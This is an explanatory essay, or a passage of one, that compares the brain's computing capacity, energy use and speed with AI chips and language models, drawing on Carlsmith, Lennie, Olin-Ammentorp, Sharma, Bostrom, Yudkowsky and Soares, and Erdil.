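Carlsmith also tried the visual cortex. EfficientNet-B2, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories, needs about 10^9 operations per image. People can recognize about ten images a second, so keeping up with them takes 10^10 FLOP/s. He then had to guess how much of the brain's capacity goes into this task and how much better people are at it. His middle estimate assumes that the task takes up 0.01 to 0.1% of the brain's capacity and that a network as good as a person would need 100 times the computation:

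10^10 × 100 ÷ 0.001 = 10^15 FLOP/s

The smaller share gives an estimate of 10^16. Other guesses for the share give a range of 10^13 to 3 × 10^17. The share is especially hard to estimate because the visual cortex also takes part in prediction, learning and movement.

### The energy limit

Physics offers a way to set an upper limit without knowing how the brain works. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing information has a minimum energy cost. Before erasure, a memory cell might hold either a zero or a one, but afterwards it is always in the same state. The second law of thermodynamics doesn't allow total disorder to fall, so the cell's surroundings must become more disordered, which means that they receive heat. The least energy for erasing one bit is:

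E = kT ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin, and T is the temperature in kelvins. The brain is at about 310 kelvins, which gives 3 × 10^-21 joules per bit. It uses about 20 watts, so the most it can erase is:

20 ÷ (3 × 10^-21) = about 7 × 10^21 bits per second

An ordinary addition of two 8-bit numbers produces one 8-bit number, so it erases at least 8 bits. If it erased only 8 bits per addition, a perfectly efficient computer running on the same power as the brain could do about 9 × 10^20 additions a second. Today's circuits for multiplying 8-bit numbers erase about 512 bits per multiplication, which would lower the limit to about 10^19 a second.

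These limits apply to computers that erase bits, but computing doesn't require erasing them. If a machine adds 5 and 3 and keeps the 5 along with the answer, it can recover the 3, so no information is lost. In theory, a brain that worked this way could do far more computation with the same energy.

Real brains seem far less efficient than this. A typical spike in the cortex uses at least ten billion times the minimum energy for erasing a bit. Several physicists and computer scientists told Carlsmith that the brain almost certainly does less than one operation's worth of useful work for each bit it has the energy to erase. He agrees and thinks it very unlikely that matching the brain takes more than 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s. Landauer's limit alone would not establish this bound, because the argument also relies on the brain's apparent inefficiency.

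### Communication between neurons

The research group AI Impacts prefers to compare how much information systems move internally. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* notes that spikes are much easier to count than whatever operations the brain performs, and that moving data is often the bottleneck in large computers. TEPS stands for traversed edges per second. It comes from a test of how quickly a computer can follow the links in a very large random network. Treating each synapse as a link and each spike as one trip along it gives:

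(1.8 to 3.2) × 10^14 synapses × 0.1 to 2 spikes per second = 0.18 to 6.4 × 10^14 TEPS

The fastest supercomputer in the 2014 rankings followed 2.3 × 10^13 links per second, near the bottom of this range. To convert the range to FLOP/s, AI Impacts looked at eight supercomputers and found that they could do roughly 500 to 600 operations for each link they followed. If the same ratio held for brains, a brain would do about 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s.

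The measure's first step is the same multiplication of synapses by spikes that Carlsmith uses, so any error in those numbers affects both estimates, although AI Impacts describes the measure as relatively independent of estimates based on computation. The conversion also depends on how engineers designed supercomputers, and using a different machine changes the result. Paul Christiano, another adviser to Open Philanthropy, estimated that a V100 can move at least ten times as much data per second as a brain. On that comparison, the brain would need no more than the V100's 10^14 FLOP/s.

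### The estimate and the computers of 2026

Carlsmith concludes that, given the right software, 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough to perform tasks as well as the human brain. He puts the chance that more than 10^21 FLOP/s is needed at less than 10%. He describes the estimates as back-of-the-envelope calculations and warns that the experts who agreed to talk to him may have favored low estimates.

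In 2020, a V100 chip had about a tenth of the capacity in Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain. NVIDIA rates its B200, a Blackwell chip, at about 4.5 × 10^15 FLOP/s with 8-bit numbers, more than four times that estimate. Carlsmith guesses that 8-bit numbers are precise enough for modelling synapses.

Memory is a much bigger obstacle. At one byte per synapse, a model of the brain would take up 100 to 1,000 terabytes. A B200 has 192 gigabytes, so storing the model would take roughly 500 to 5,000 of them. The model would also have to read a synapse's strength each time a spike arrived, which adds up to 10 to 1,000 terabytes a second. A B200 reads about 8 terabytes a second. A system that doesn't imitate synapses might need much less memory, as today's language models do.

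These models are the best evidence so far on whether 10^15 FLOP/s is enough. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash uses 16 billion parameters per token, which takes about 32 billion operations. At 50 tokens a second, it needs 1.6 × 10^12 FLOP/s, about 1/600 of Carlsmith's estimate. Developers of the strongest models don't publish the models' sizes, but even a model that used a trillion parameters per token would need only 10^14 FLOP/s at that speed. Both figures leave out the computation needed to draw on earlier parts of the conversation.

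Carlsmith wanted his estimate to cover tasks such as solving a complex software problem within an hour and getting a perfect score in the Putnam, a very difficult mathematics competition for undergraduates. AI systems now routinely write complex software, and they have proved theorems far harder than Putnam problems. Some of these proofs took many copies of a model working at once, which used much more computation than a single copy. Still, progress since 2020 supports the view that much human intellectual work needs no more than 10^15 FLOP/s, and it makes estimates of 10^21 look too high for that work.

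AI systems' success with text is weaker evidence of how much computation the brain as a whole does. As Carlsmith points out, multiplying two long numbers takes a person a lot of mental effort but a computer only one operation, because brains didn't evolve to do arithmetic. They didn't evolve to write software either. Seeing, moving and learning a new skill from a few attempts would be fairer tests, but success with text doesn't show how much computation they require.

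The same progress is evidence against forecasts based only on hardware. Japan's Fugaku supercomputer could already do about 4 × 10^17 FLOP/s in 2020, hundreds of times Carlsmith's central estimate, but nobody had software that could do a person's work on it. Developers had to spend years improving their models and training them, which takes far more computation than running them.

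## How much energy does a brain or a machine spend on thinking?

A computer with the same FLOP/s as the brain could still use far more power. The standard figure for the human brain is 20 watts, while a single B200 chip uses about 1,000. But the chip may be answering hundreds of people at once, and the brain uses power even during sleep. Comparing their efficiency requires dividing the energy each uses by the amount it produces of some shared output. Researchers who chose different outputs have reached opposite conclusions about which is more efficient.

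### How researchers measure the brain's 20 watts

The brain runs almost entirely on glucose, a sugar in the blood, and stores very little of it, so researchers can estimate how much power it uses from how fast it takes up glucose. *The metabolic costs of cognition* (Jamadar, Behler and colleagues, 2025) describes the main method, positron emission tomography (PET). Researchers inject a radioactive form of glucose, which brain cells absorb normally but can't fully break down. It collects in the most active tissue, where a scanner detects its radiation.

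Lennie (2003), in *The Cost of Cortical Computation*, quotes a median of 77 milligrams of glucose a minute for young adults. A gram of glucose releases about 15,600 joules when it burns, so the brain's power is:

0.077 g/min × 15,600 J/g ÷ 60 s/min = 20 W

Other estimates are somewhat lower, such as the 17 watts used by Jamadar and colleagues. The brain makes up about 2% of an adult's weight but uses 20% of the body's energy at rest. In young children, its share of the energy is closer to half.

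### Where the energy goes

A neuron pumps sodium out and potassium in, which maintains a voltage across its membrane and keeps it ready to fire. Spikes and synaptic signals let some of the sodium and potassium flow back, and the pumps then restore the balance. The pumps run on ATP, the molecule that delivers energy within cells.

*An energy budget for signaling in the grey matter of the brain* (Attwell and Laughlin, 2001) estimated how much ATP each part of this process needs in rodents. Grey matter is the tissue that contains neurons' cell bodies and most of their synapses. The table compares the paper's budget with a later one that Jamadar and colleagues quote.

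| Use of energy in grey matter | 2001 budget | Later budget |
|---|---|---|
| Sending spikes | 47% | 9% |
| Signalling across synapses | 34% | 49% |
| Maintaining the resting voltage | 13% | 20% |
| Recycling the chemical glutamate | 3% | 4% |
| Calcium entering the sending side of synapses | 3% | 8% |
| Cell upkeep | not included | 11% |

The largest change is in the estimated energy used by spikes. *Synapses*, a review of the brain's energy use, explains that Attwell and Laughlin had relied on data from the squid's giant axon. There, sodium and potassium flow in opposite directions at the same time, which wastes energy. The overlap is much shorter in vertebrates. *Cerebral blood flow and energy demand* describes measurements in which the sodium entering during a spike was only 25% above the theoretical minimum.

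Signalling uses about 70% of the energy in the later budget for grey matter, but only 18% in white matter, which consists mostly of long-distance fibres. In *Non-signalling energy use in the developing rat brain*, Engl, Jolivet and colleagues (2016) put the share directly related to information processing at about half for the whole brain. They blocked other processes one at a time in slices of young rats' brains and measured how much oxygen use fell. Of the processes they blocked, rebuilding the cells' internal scaffolding and making fats used the most energy. Both may use more in a growing brain than in an adult's.

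Even the energy used for information processing goes mostly to moving information. Levy and Calvert (2020), in *Computation in the human cerebral cortex uses less than 0.2 watts*, separated computation, which is what a neuron does with its inputs, from communication, which is sending signals to other neurons. They estimated that long-distance communication in the cortex used over 20 times as much energy as computation. In a 2021 version, *Cerebral cortical communication overshadows computational energy-use*, they revised the figures to 0.1 watts for computation and 3.5 watts for communication, a ratio of 35.

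Computer chips can also use far more energy moving data than computing with it. Adding two 32-bit numbers takes about 20 femtojoules (2 × 10^-14 joules), but fetching them from memory can take 64,000 times as much, according to figures quoted in *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs*. Moving data limits a language model's energy efficiency as well as its speed.

### How energy limits firing

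Lennie applied Attwell and Laughlin's method to human neurons, which are larger than a rat's and have more synapses. One spike in the human cortex uses about 2.4 billion ATP molecules, mostly because it sets off currents at thousands of synapses. After upkeep and resting voltages, about 13% of the cortex's energy remains for spikes. Dividing the ATP available to the pumps by the amount they need for each spike, and by the number of neurons, gives:

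6.5 × 10^18 ATP/s ÷ (2.2 × 10^9 ATP/spike × 1.9 × 10^10 neurons) = 0.16 spikes per second per neuron

An average neuron could then fire only once every six seconds. Lennie defines a strong signal as ten spikes in 200 milliseconds, or 50 per second. The cortex has enough energy for about 1 neuron in 312 to send such a signal at any moment, if the rest are silent.

The true average firing rate is probably higher. When Lennie chose every uncertain value so that spikes would use less energy, the estimate rose to 0.94 per second. The later finding that axons waste little energy also suggests a higher rate. But even if transmission along axons and dendrites used no energy, the estimate would less than double, because synapses account for most of the remaining energy use. AI Impacts' *Metabolic Estimates of Rate of Cortical Firing* (2015) concludes that the average is unlikely to be much above one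 spike per second. Recordings often suggest higher rates, such as the 4 Hz quoted in Quanta Magazine's *How Much Energy Does It Take To Think?* (2025), but electrodes detect active neurons more easily than silent ones.

The brain could not sustain much higher firing rates. Lennie calculated that an average of 1.8 spikes per second would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses, and 13 per second would take more than the whole body uses. At 100 per second, the cortex alone would use 79 times its normal energy, or roughly 700 watts.

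Neurons would transmit more information if they fired faster. The neuroscientist Zahid Padamsey told Quanta Magazine that a neuron sends the most information when it fires at about 250 Hz, but sends the most per unit of energy at below 10 Hz. Many synapses also fail to pass on a signal about 80% of the time. Natural selection seems to have favoured energy efficiency over the maximum rate of transmission.

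The energy supply also limits how much of the cortex can work at once. If 3% of the neurons in each active region were sending strong signals, less than 10% of the cortex could be active. Lennie suggests that attention partly serves to allocate this limited supply. But a limit on total activity doesn't explain why people make decisions one at a time, since the brain could in principle divide the same energy among several small tasks.

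### Hard thinking takes about one extra watt

Concentrating on a difficult task raises the brain's total energy use by only about 5%, according to Jamadar and colleagues. *The restless brain* credits Louis Sokoloff, Seymour Kety and their colleagues with noticing more than half a century ago that tasks had little effect on the total.

Energy use can change much more within individual brain regions. Glucose use in the visual cortex rises by about 50% when someone goes from darkness to watching a rich, flickering pattern. But only the regions involved in a task become more active, and some others become less active.

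Hard thinking adds 5 per cent to the brain's 20 watts, or 1 watt. Eight hours of it therefore takes about 29,000 extra joules, the energy in two grams of sugar. Padamsey argues that people still find such work tiring because they evolved where food was scarce.

Even at rest, the brain regulates the body, consolidates memories and, on one view, constantly predicts what will happen next. Jamadar and colleagues also describe evidence that background activity keeps neurons close to firing, so that they can respond quickly when a task begins. With much less background activity, the brain would use less energy but respond more slowly.

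### Six joules per word

Many comparisons set the brain's 20 watts against the power of a large computer. In *Brain-inspired energy efficient technologies for next-generation artificial intelligence*, Chiel, Coggan and colleagues (2026) call brains by far the most energy-efficient computing devices known and note that the largest supercomputer uses over a million times as much power. However, such a machine also does far more arithmetic than the equivalent of one brain. According to Stiefel and Coggan (2023), in *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence*, the Frontier supercomputer used 21 million watts to run at 1.7 × 10^18 FLOP/s. That speed is about 1,700 times Carlsmith's central estimate for a brain, so on that estimate Frontier used about 600 times as much energy per operation as a brain.

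Olin-Ammentorp (2025), in *More than MACs*, compares energy per word instead, since people and language models both produce words. People in conversation typically speak about 200 words a minute:

20 J/s ÷ (200 words/min ÷ 60 s/min) = 6 joules per word

The result is 4 joules per word at 300 words a minute and 12 joules per word at 100. Olin-Ammentorp then took published measurements for 12 language models running on NVIDIA chips and found that the models used significantly less energy per word. The calculation assumes two tokens per word. English text usually has closer to one (the typist's page has 480 words and 500 tokens), so the models' advantage was probably larger than calculated.

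Some models may not have this advantage. *Photons = Tokens* (Litowitz, Polson and Sokolov, 2026) gives a range of 0.36 to 7.2 joules per output token, depending on the model's size, with a middle value of 1.8. At one token per word, the top of that range is slightly above the brain's 6 joules.

Hidden reasoning adds much more to the energy a response uses. In the test where GPT-6 Astra wrote about 10,000 tokens before starting its answer, a 500-token answer would bring the total to about 10,500. OpenAI doesn't publish Astra's energy use, but at 1.8 joules per token the whole response would take about 18,900 joules, or 39 joules for each word the user sees. A human brain uses about 18,900 joules in 16 minutes. On these figures, the model uses less energy than the brain if a person would need more than about 16 minutes to solve the same problem.

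### Energy per token and the number of users

The models' low energy use depends on batching, which spreads the energy of loading a model's parameters over many users. Olin-Ammentorp describes the effect with a simple formula, where b is the number of requests in the batch:

E(b) = (mb + k) ÷ b

Here k is the energy needed to load the parameters once, and m is the energy that each request adds. The formula equals m + k/b, so a larger batch size b reduces the loading energy per token but doesn't change m.

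The earlier model with 16 billion one-byte parameters shows how large the effect can be. Loading its parameters takes 2 milliseconds, and reading each user's conversation record takes about 0.03 milliseconds. If the chip draws 1,000 watts throughout, k is 2 joules and m is about 0.03 joules.

| Users in the batch | Tokens per second for each user | Joules per token |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 490 | 2.0 |
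| 16 | 400 | 0.16 |
| 128 | 167 | 0.047 |
| 512 | 56 | 0.035 |

A token generated for a single user takes almost 60 times as much energy as one generated in a batch of 512. A model like GPT-3 has to read 350 gigabytes per token, which would take about 44 joules on the same hardware. With one user, it would use seven times as much energy per word as a brain, and it would need about eight simultaneous users to match the brain.

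A brain serves only one person, so it can't use batching. But it stores information where it is used, so it doesn't have to move the strength of every synapse to a processor. A robot that has to respond immediately and shares its model with no other users would lose much of the energy advantage that language models have in data centres.

### Operations per joule

Olin-Ammentorp also compares the brain and AI chips by the energy they use for each operation. If a brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses and each receives an average of 0.7 spikes per second, then:

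(10^14 to 10^15) × 0.7 ÷ 20 W = 3.5 to 35 trillion synaptic operations per joule

Most of the 170 AI chips in a survey fell below the lower end of this range, but some that work with 4-bit or 8-bit numbers approached or exceeded it. Olin-Ammentorp expects the gap to narrow and possibly disappear within a decade.

In contrast, Sharma (2026), in *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale*, estimates that brains are still between 1.5 and 3.5 orders of magnitude more efficient per joule, or roughly 30 to 3,000 times. Sharma credits the brain with far more operations and AI hardware with fewer:

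| | Olin-Ammentorp | Sharma |
|---|---|---|
| Brain, operations per second | 7 × 10^13 to 7 × 10^14 | 10^15 to 10^17 |
| Brain, operations per joule | 3.5 × 10^12 to 3.5 × 10^13 | 5 × 10^13 to 5 × 10^15 |
| AI hardware, operations per joule | above 3.5 × 10^12 for the best chips | 10^12 in sustained use |

Sharma's lower figure for hardware is reasonable, because manufacturers' ratings assume that a chip's arithmetic units are always in use. The higher figure for the brain is more doubtful, because it depends on uncertain choices about what to count as an operation. Those same choices make estimates of the brain's FLOP/s vary widely.

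Even if Sharma's figures are right, a brain can still use more energy per word than a language model. Sharma's central estimate of 10^16 operations per second gives 3 × 10^15 operations in the 0.3 seconds it takes to say a word. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash needs about 3.2 × 10^10 operations per token. At Sharma's rate of 10^12 per joule, a token takes 0.032 joules, and the comparison becomes:

| | Brain | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
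|---|---|---|
| Operations per word | 3 × 10^15 | 3.2 × 10^10 |
| Operations per joule | 5 × 10^14 | 10^12 |
| Joules per word | 6 | 0.032 |

The brain does 500 times as many operations per joule as the model but uses almost 190 times as much energy per word, because it does nearly 100,000 times as many operations in the time it takes to say one. Many of those operations support seeing, balancing and other work that the model doesn't do. Joules per word therefore depend on how many operations accompany each word as well as on how efficient the machinery is.

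Sorting photographs takes a machine less energy than it takes a brain, an exception to Sharma's claim that a 20-watt cortex outperforms hundreds or thousands of watts of AI hardware at pattern recognition. EfficientNet-B2 needs about 10^9 operations per image, which take 0.001 joules at Sharma's rate. Even a network that needed 100 times as many operations to match a person would use 0.1 joules per image, while a brain that recognizes ten images a second uses 2 joules for each.

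### Cooling, idle time and the rest of the body

Measurements of a chip's power leave out cooling, power conversion and networking. Sharma notes that data centres typically use 1.2 to 1.5 times as much electricity as their computing equipment alone. Hardware also draws power while it waits for requests. If a chip drew full power all day but produced tokens only half the time, the energy per token would double.

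The brain's 20 watts leave out the heart, lungs and other organs that keep it alive. A whole person uses about 100 watts. People also have idle time. They speak about 16,000 words a day on average, according to a figure that Litowitz and colleagues quote, but their brains run for all 24 hours. The following results come from applying different boundaries to the same speaker and a model that uses 1.8 joules per token:

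| What one counts | Joules per word |
|---|---|
| Person: only the extra watt for concentrating | 0.3 |
| Person: the brain while speaking | 6 |
| Person: the whole body while speaking | 30 |
| Person: the brain all day, divided by the words spoken | 108 |
| Model: the answer alone | 1.9 |
| Model: the answer and 10,000 reasoning tokens | 39 |

Whether the brain or the machine uses less energy depends on which rows one compares. Olin-Ammentorp includes the brain's whole 20 watts because a person can't switch off vision or the regulation of the body to speak. That is sensible for estimating the energy a brain uses, but less useful for someone deciding whether to write a page or have a model write it, because the writer's brain and body will use nearly the same energy either way.

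### The energy cost of learning

None of these figures includes the energy that went into learning. In New Delhi on 20 February 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, answered a question about the energy required to train AI by saying, "It also takes a lot of energy to train a human." He counted 20 years of life and all the food eaten in that time. TweakTown's *OpenAI boss says AI is energy efficient* quotes him as calling it unfair to compare the energy used to train a model with the energy a trained person uses to answer one question.

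At 100 watts, a person uses 6.3 × 10^10 joules, or 17.5 megawatt-hours, in their first 20 years. Olin-Ammentorp estimates that 25 years of human life takes about as much energy as training a model with 10 billion parameters. Training one of the strongest models takes far more, possibly tens of gigawatt-hours according to Litowitz and colleagues. About 570 people together use 10 gigawatt-hours in their first 20 years.

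But millions of people can use the same trained model. Litowitz and colleagues report that Google's models processed about 980 trillion tokens a month by mid-2025. Spreading the energy of a 20-gigawatt-hour training run over a month's tokens would add only 0.07 joules to each. A person who speaks 16,000 words a day for 40 years after growing up says about 230 million words. Spreading the energy used in the person's first 20 years over those words adds about 270 joules to each. Altman's comparison therefore favours AI if one accepts what it counts.

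*Altman's AI Energy Comparison to Human Development Draws Flak*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, reports that industry leaders and sustainability advocates criticized the remark. The comparison is weak because children would need nearly as much food if they learned nothing, while a company's decision to train a model causes almost all of the electricity use that follows. Counting only the brain's energy reduces the 17.5 megawatt-hours to 3.5. Counting only an extra watt for eight hours of concentration a day reduces it to 58 kilowatt-hours, 300 times less.

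Altman also counted human evolution and inherited knowledge as part of the energy required for human intelligence, according to Tom's Hardware. But language models learn from text that people wrote, so they depend on the same evolution and knowledge. A fair comparison would include that history for both or for neither. It would also have to include the failed experiments and earlier models that contributed to a successful training run.

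Olin-Ammentorp's comparison treats learning in the brain as though it could involve every synapse, but a particular experience changes only some of them. People can also learn a new fact in seconds and use it immediately, while developers usually have to retrain a model to change what is stored in its parameters. Dividing a lifetime's energy by the number of synapses doesn't account for this ability.

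### Bits per joule

Another measure of efficiency is bits per joule. A person's behavioural throughput of 10 bits per second, divided by the brain's 20 watts, gives 0.5 bits per joule. A model that uses 1.8 joules for a token of 4.8 characters produces about 2.7 bits per joule, again assuming one bit per character. Counting the whole body's power lowers the human figure to 0.1 bits per joule, while counting only the extra watt used for concentrating raises it to 10.

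Takahashi and Hayashi (2026), in *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence*, propose that such comparisons report two quantities separately. The first measures learning, as the amount of new information about its surroundings that a system stores per joule. The second measures control, as the number of bits' worth of distinguishable outcomes that a system can reliably bring about per joule. A thermostat, for example, might do well on the second measure without learning anything.

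They argue that neither number means much unless researchers state exactly which energy they counted. To show why, they imagine a memory that contains only zeros. In principle, a machine can copy any data into it while releasing almost no heat, so the information gained per joule has no upper limit. This doesn't violate the Landauer limit, because clearing the memory beforehand took energy. If the calculation includes that energy, the limit applies again.

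Copying with almost no heat would also take an extremely long time. Takahashi and Hayashi therefore recommend reporting bits per second alongside bits per joule. In their checklist, they ask researchers to state whether they included cooling, idle power and training, what baseline they used, how long they measured and how they estimated the information.

They demonstrate the method on two language models, with 410 million and 1 billion parameters. On a standard test, the smaller model needs 3.44 bits to encode each token and the larger one 2.98. Over a billion tokens, the larger model saves about 450 million bits. They estimate that its training took 4.4 billion joules more:

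4.5 × 10^8 bits ÷ 4.4 × 10^9 J = about 0.1 bits per joule

The result depends on the choice of a billion tokens. With ten billion, the same two models would give 1 bit per joule instead of 0.1. The measure is useful for comparing models tested under identical rules, but the 0.1 can't be compared with a person's half a bit per joule, which measures output and leaves out learning.

### Spending more energy to go faster

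Just to power a cortex that used 700 watts, an animal would have to eat about seven times as much as a person does. It would also have to get rid of the heat. Natural selection therefore favoured neurons that fire rarely, even though faster firing would have carried more information.

Data centres can buy more power if the results are worth the cost. Litowitz and colleagues put the price of industrial electricity in the United States at 7 to 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. A million tokens at 1.8 joules each use half a kilowatt-hour, which costs about 4 cents. In the batching example, reducing the batch from 512 users to 16 makes each user's output seven times faster but uses 4.4 times as much energy per token, or 0.16 joules. The chip also serves far fewer people, which is a larger expense than the extra energy.

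Stiefel and Coggan argued in 2023 that AI far more intelligent than people was highly unlikely in the foreseeable future because it would need more energy than civilization could supply. Chiel and colleagues explain that the benchmark for the underlying calculation was a project to simulate a mouse brain in biological detail. AI systems don't have to simulate a brain, so the calculation is a poor guide to how much energy they need.

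Sharma's analysis suggests, by contrast, that the total energy supply does not limit AI systems to their present speed. Data centres used about 0.24% of the world's primary energy in 2024. If all the world's primary energy went into computing, today's hardware could do about 2 × 10^25 operations per second, as many as two billion brains by Sharma's central estimate. Individual data centres can still run short of power, and each chip can shed only so much heat.

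## Do fast transistors mean that machines can think thousands of times faster?

Data centres can use more electricity to run faster, up to a limit set by their hardware. A well-known estimate of that limit is based on comparing transistors with neurons. By this estimate, a machine could think thousands of times faster than a person, regardless of how slow current AI systems are.

### Bostrom's version

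The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the argument in *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about AI far more capable than people. He puts a neuron's peak rate at about 200 Hz and a microprocessor's clock rate at about 2 billion Hz, which is ten million times higher. AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reproduces the passage.

He uses the hundred-step argument to infer that the brain can't quickly do anything that takes a long series of steps, not that a machine would think ten million times faster. Many important algorithms are hard to split into parallel parts. A mind that combined the brain's parallel pattern matching with fast serial processing could therefore do many tasks far more efficiently.

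Bostrom also compares how fast signals travel. Nerve fibres carry them at 120 metres per second or less, while light travels at 300 million metres per second. If any two parts of a system must be able to exchange a signal and a reply within 10 milliseconds, the signal has 5 milliseconds to travel each way. The fastest nerve fibre can carry it 60 centimetres in that time, so a biological brain has to be smaller than about 0.11 cubic metres, while an electronic system could be the size of a dwarf planet.

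The book *Superintelligence* uses the term "speed superintelligence" for a mind that does what a human mind does, but faster. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the book, contrasts this with a group of minds working together and with a mind that can do intellectual tasks people can't. The outside world would seem very slow to a speed superintelligence. At 10,000 times human speed, it would do 2.8 hours of human thinking every second, and a person's 200-millisecond reaction would seem to take 33 minutes.

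### Yudkowsky and Soares's calculation

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns of extinction from advanced AI. They get the figure of 10,000 in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), and explain it in *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, on the book's website:

10^9 switches/s ÷ 10^2 spikes/s ÷ 1,000 switches per spike = 10,000

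The calculation has these premises:

- A transistor can switch on and off at least a billion times a second.
- Even the fastest neurons fire only a hundred times a second.
- Reproducing the effect of one spike takes no more than 1,000 switches in a row, each depending on the last.
- Working out whether a neuron should fire doesn't take a much longer chain than that.
- People have found out how to make computers do the right kind of computation.

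It also assumes that signals can get from one part of the machine to another without much delay, which Yudkowsky and Soares don't discuss.

For the third premise, they imagine a spike whose strength changes through 999 interactions along its path, which can only be calculated one at a time. They consider this very generous. For the fourth, they know of no scientific consensus but would be surprised if the shortest possible chain were well over 1,000 switches, because biological computation tends to be much more parallel than serial.

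Yudkowsky and Soares offer the calculation as an illustration of what physics allows, using transistors that already existed in 2025. They say they are not predicting how many transistor operations it would take to simulate a neuron down to its chemical signals. They also don't think the simplest imaginable device would work, in which each neuron is either on or off and fixed circuits determine what happens next. Real spikes vary more than that, and a device with fixed circuits couldn't learn.

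Their figure for transistors is conservative, since a signal usually passes through a dozen or more of them in a single clock cycle. The figure for neurons is less certain. Some neurons fire several hundred times a second, and the brain can use differences in timing of about a millisecond. If a machine had to update every neuron 1,000 times a second to match that timing, the ratio would fall from 10,000 to 1,000. Using the cortex's average of about one spike per second would raise it to a million, but a low average doesn't mean that a neuron responds slowly.

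### Erdil's objection

In *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, published in 2024, a year before the book, Ege Erdil calls it "a sloppy argument" to compare clock rates with firing rates and conclude that AIs think faster. He objects that no useful computation on a GPU takes as little as a nanosecond, and estimates that one token takes about 28 million clock cycles. Erdil told a commenter that Yudkowsky had already used the comparison in a 2010 debate with the economist Robin Hanson.

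Erdil prefers to compare total computing capacity. By his figures, a brain does about 10^15 FLOP/s, roughly as much as NVIDIA's H100 chip, and a leading language model in 2024 needed 10^11 to 10^12 operations per token. A brain's capacity would therefore be enough to run such a model at 1,000 to 10,000 tokens a second. He concluded that the models of that year didn't think faster than people in any meaningful sense. He would consider AI faster in one important sense if all the world's AIs did far more arithmetic than all its people, whose total he estimates at 8 × 10^24 FLOP/s.

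But capacity alone doesn't determine speed. Erdil's typical model performs 200 matrix multiplications in a row for each token, and a neuron takes about 5 milliseconds to respond to its inputs. If each multiplication took one round of neural responses, a brain running the model would need:

200 steps × 5 ms = 1 second per token

It might be able to work on thousands of conversations at once, but each would advance by only one token a second. The A100 in Erdil's estimate takes 20 milliseconds per token, so it completes the same chain of steps 50 times faster.

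On Carlsmith's central estimate, about 2,200 of NVIDIA's B200 chips have as much computing capacity as 10,000 brains. We can't tell from their FLOP/s whether those chips could run one mind at 10,000 times human speed or only 10,000 minds at human speed.

Erdil has a stronger point about quality. Developers can make a model faster by giving it fewer layers, but its answers get worse. A calculator is faster than any language model, but nobody would say it thinks faster. Erdil also notes that the machine's lead depends greatly on the task. Computers multiply 32-bit numbers at least ten billion times faster than people, but a model writing 50 tokens a second was only about 20 times faster than a quick typist. Yudkowsky and Soares mention calculators as an everyday example of how fast machines become once people find the right computation. Calculators are a poor guide to other tasks, though, because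 a chip has circuits that multiply two numbers directly, while a model needs billions of multiplications to produce one word.

### How much work does one spike represent?

Some critics of the 2025 calculation think 1,000 operations per spike is far too few. A typical neuron has 1,000 to 10,000 synapses, and if neurons fire about once a second, it receives that many spikes for each one it sends. Counting one addition per incoming spike gives 1,000 to 10,000 additions per spike sent. NVIDIA's V100 has about 200,000 transistor cycles available for every operation it completes, so those additions would correspond to 200 million to 2 billion transistor operations.

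Yudkowsky and Soares's figure of 1,000 operations covers only those that have to happen one after another, not all the work that a spike represents, so this objection is much weaker than it would otherwise be. A machine with one adding circuit needs 999 steps to add 1,000 numbers. A machine with 500 can add 500 pairs at once, then add the results in pairs, and finish in 10 rounds. It still does 999 additions, but its serial depth, the length of the longest chain of steps in which each needs the result of the one before, falls from 999 to 10. If neurons turn out to be more complicated than people thought, a machine will need more circuits to imitate them, but it will need more time only if the extra operations have to wait for one another.

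The artificial network that imitates a single neuron makes it possible to check the numbers. Beniaguev, Segev and London (2021), in *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, put its depth at five to eight layers. On Carlsmith's figures it needs about 20 million operations for each simulated millisecond, but most of these can happen at the same time. Suppose the network has seven layers and each unit combines 10,000 inputs. Each layer then takes one multiplication and 14 rounds of addition:

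7 layers × 15 operations = 105 operations in series

At eight clock cycles per operation, the chain is 840 cycles long, close to the book's 1,000 switches. But the chain covers only one millisecond of the neuron's activity, while the book's 1,000 switches cover 10 milliseconds. At a billion cycles a second, the machine would run about 1,200 times faster than the neuron instead of 10,000.

This is a rough estimate, and the network doesn't include learning. Still, it suggests that the critics are right about the total amount of work and that Yudkowsky and Soares are right, to within about a factor of ten, about the length of the chain.

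### Distance

Doing more in parallel takes more circuits, which take up more space, and signals need time to cross that space. In the comments on Erdil's post, an engineer who works on AI chips proposed hardware with a separate multiplying circuit for every parameter, much as every synapse in a brain has its own machinery. An H100 has the equivalent of about 560,000 such circuits, so a model the size of GPT-3 would need 310,000 times as much silicon as an H100. The engineer calculated that the model could still run one to two million times faster than a brain.

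Erdil replied that a chip with 10^15 of these circuits, about one for every synapse in a brain, would cover about two square kilometres. Light takes 3.3 microseconds to travel a kilometre, so a single timing signal for the whole chip couldn't exceed about 300,000 cycles a second. That is only 300 times the 1,000 cycles a second that the engineer attributed to the brain. The engineer answered that nobody would build it as one chip. Each layer of the model would instead run on its own cluster of chips, with short distances inside each cluster and fibre-optic links between clusters.

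The distance signals must travel makes a million-fold speedup very hard but easily allows a thousand-fold one. By Bostrom's figures, light travels 2.5 million times faster than signals in the fastest nerve fibres. In a machine that thinks 10,000 times faster than a brain, signals have a ten-thousandth of the time to arrive. The machine could therefore be 250 times as wide as a brain, or nearly 40 metres, before distance slowed it down more than the brain's own size slows the brain.

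Real networks are much slower than light. A message takes 1.07 microseconds to make one hop in LineShine, a supercomputer in Shenzhen, and light would travel 320 metres in that time. If a brain simulation had to wait for one such hop per simulated millisecond, the network alone would limit it to about 930 times the brain's speed.

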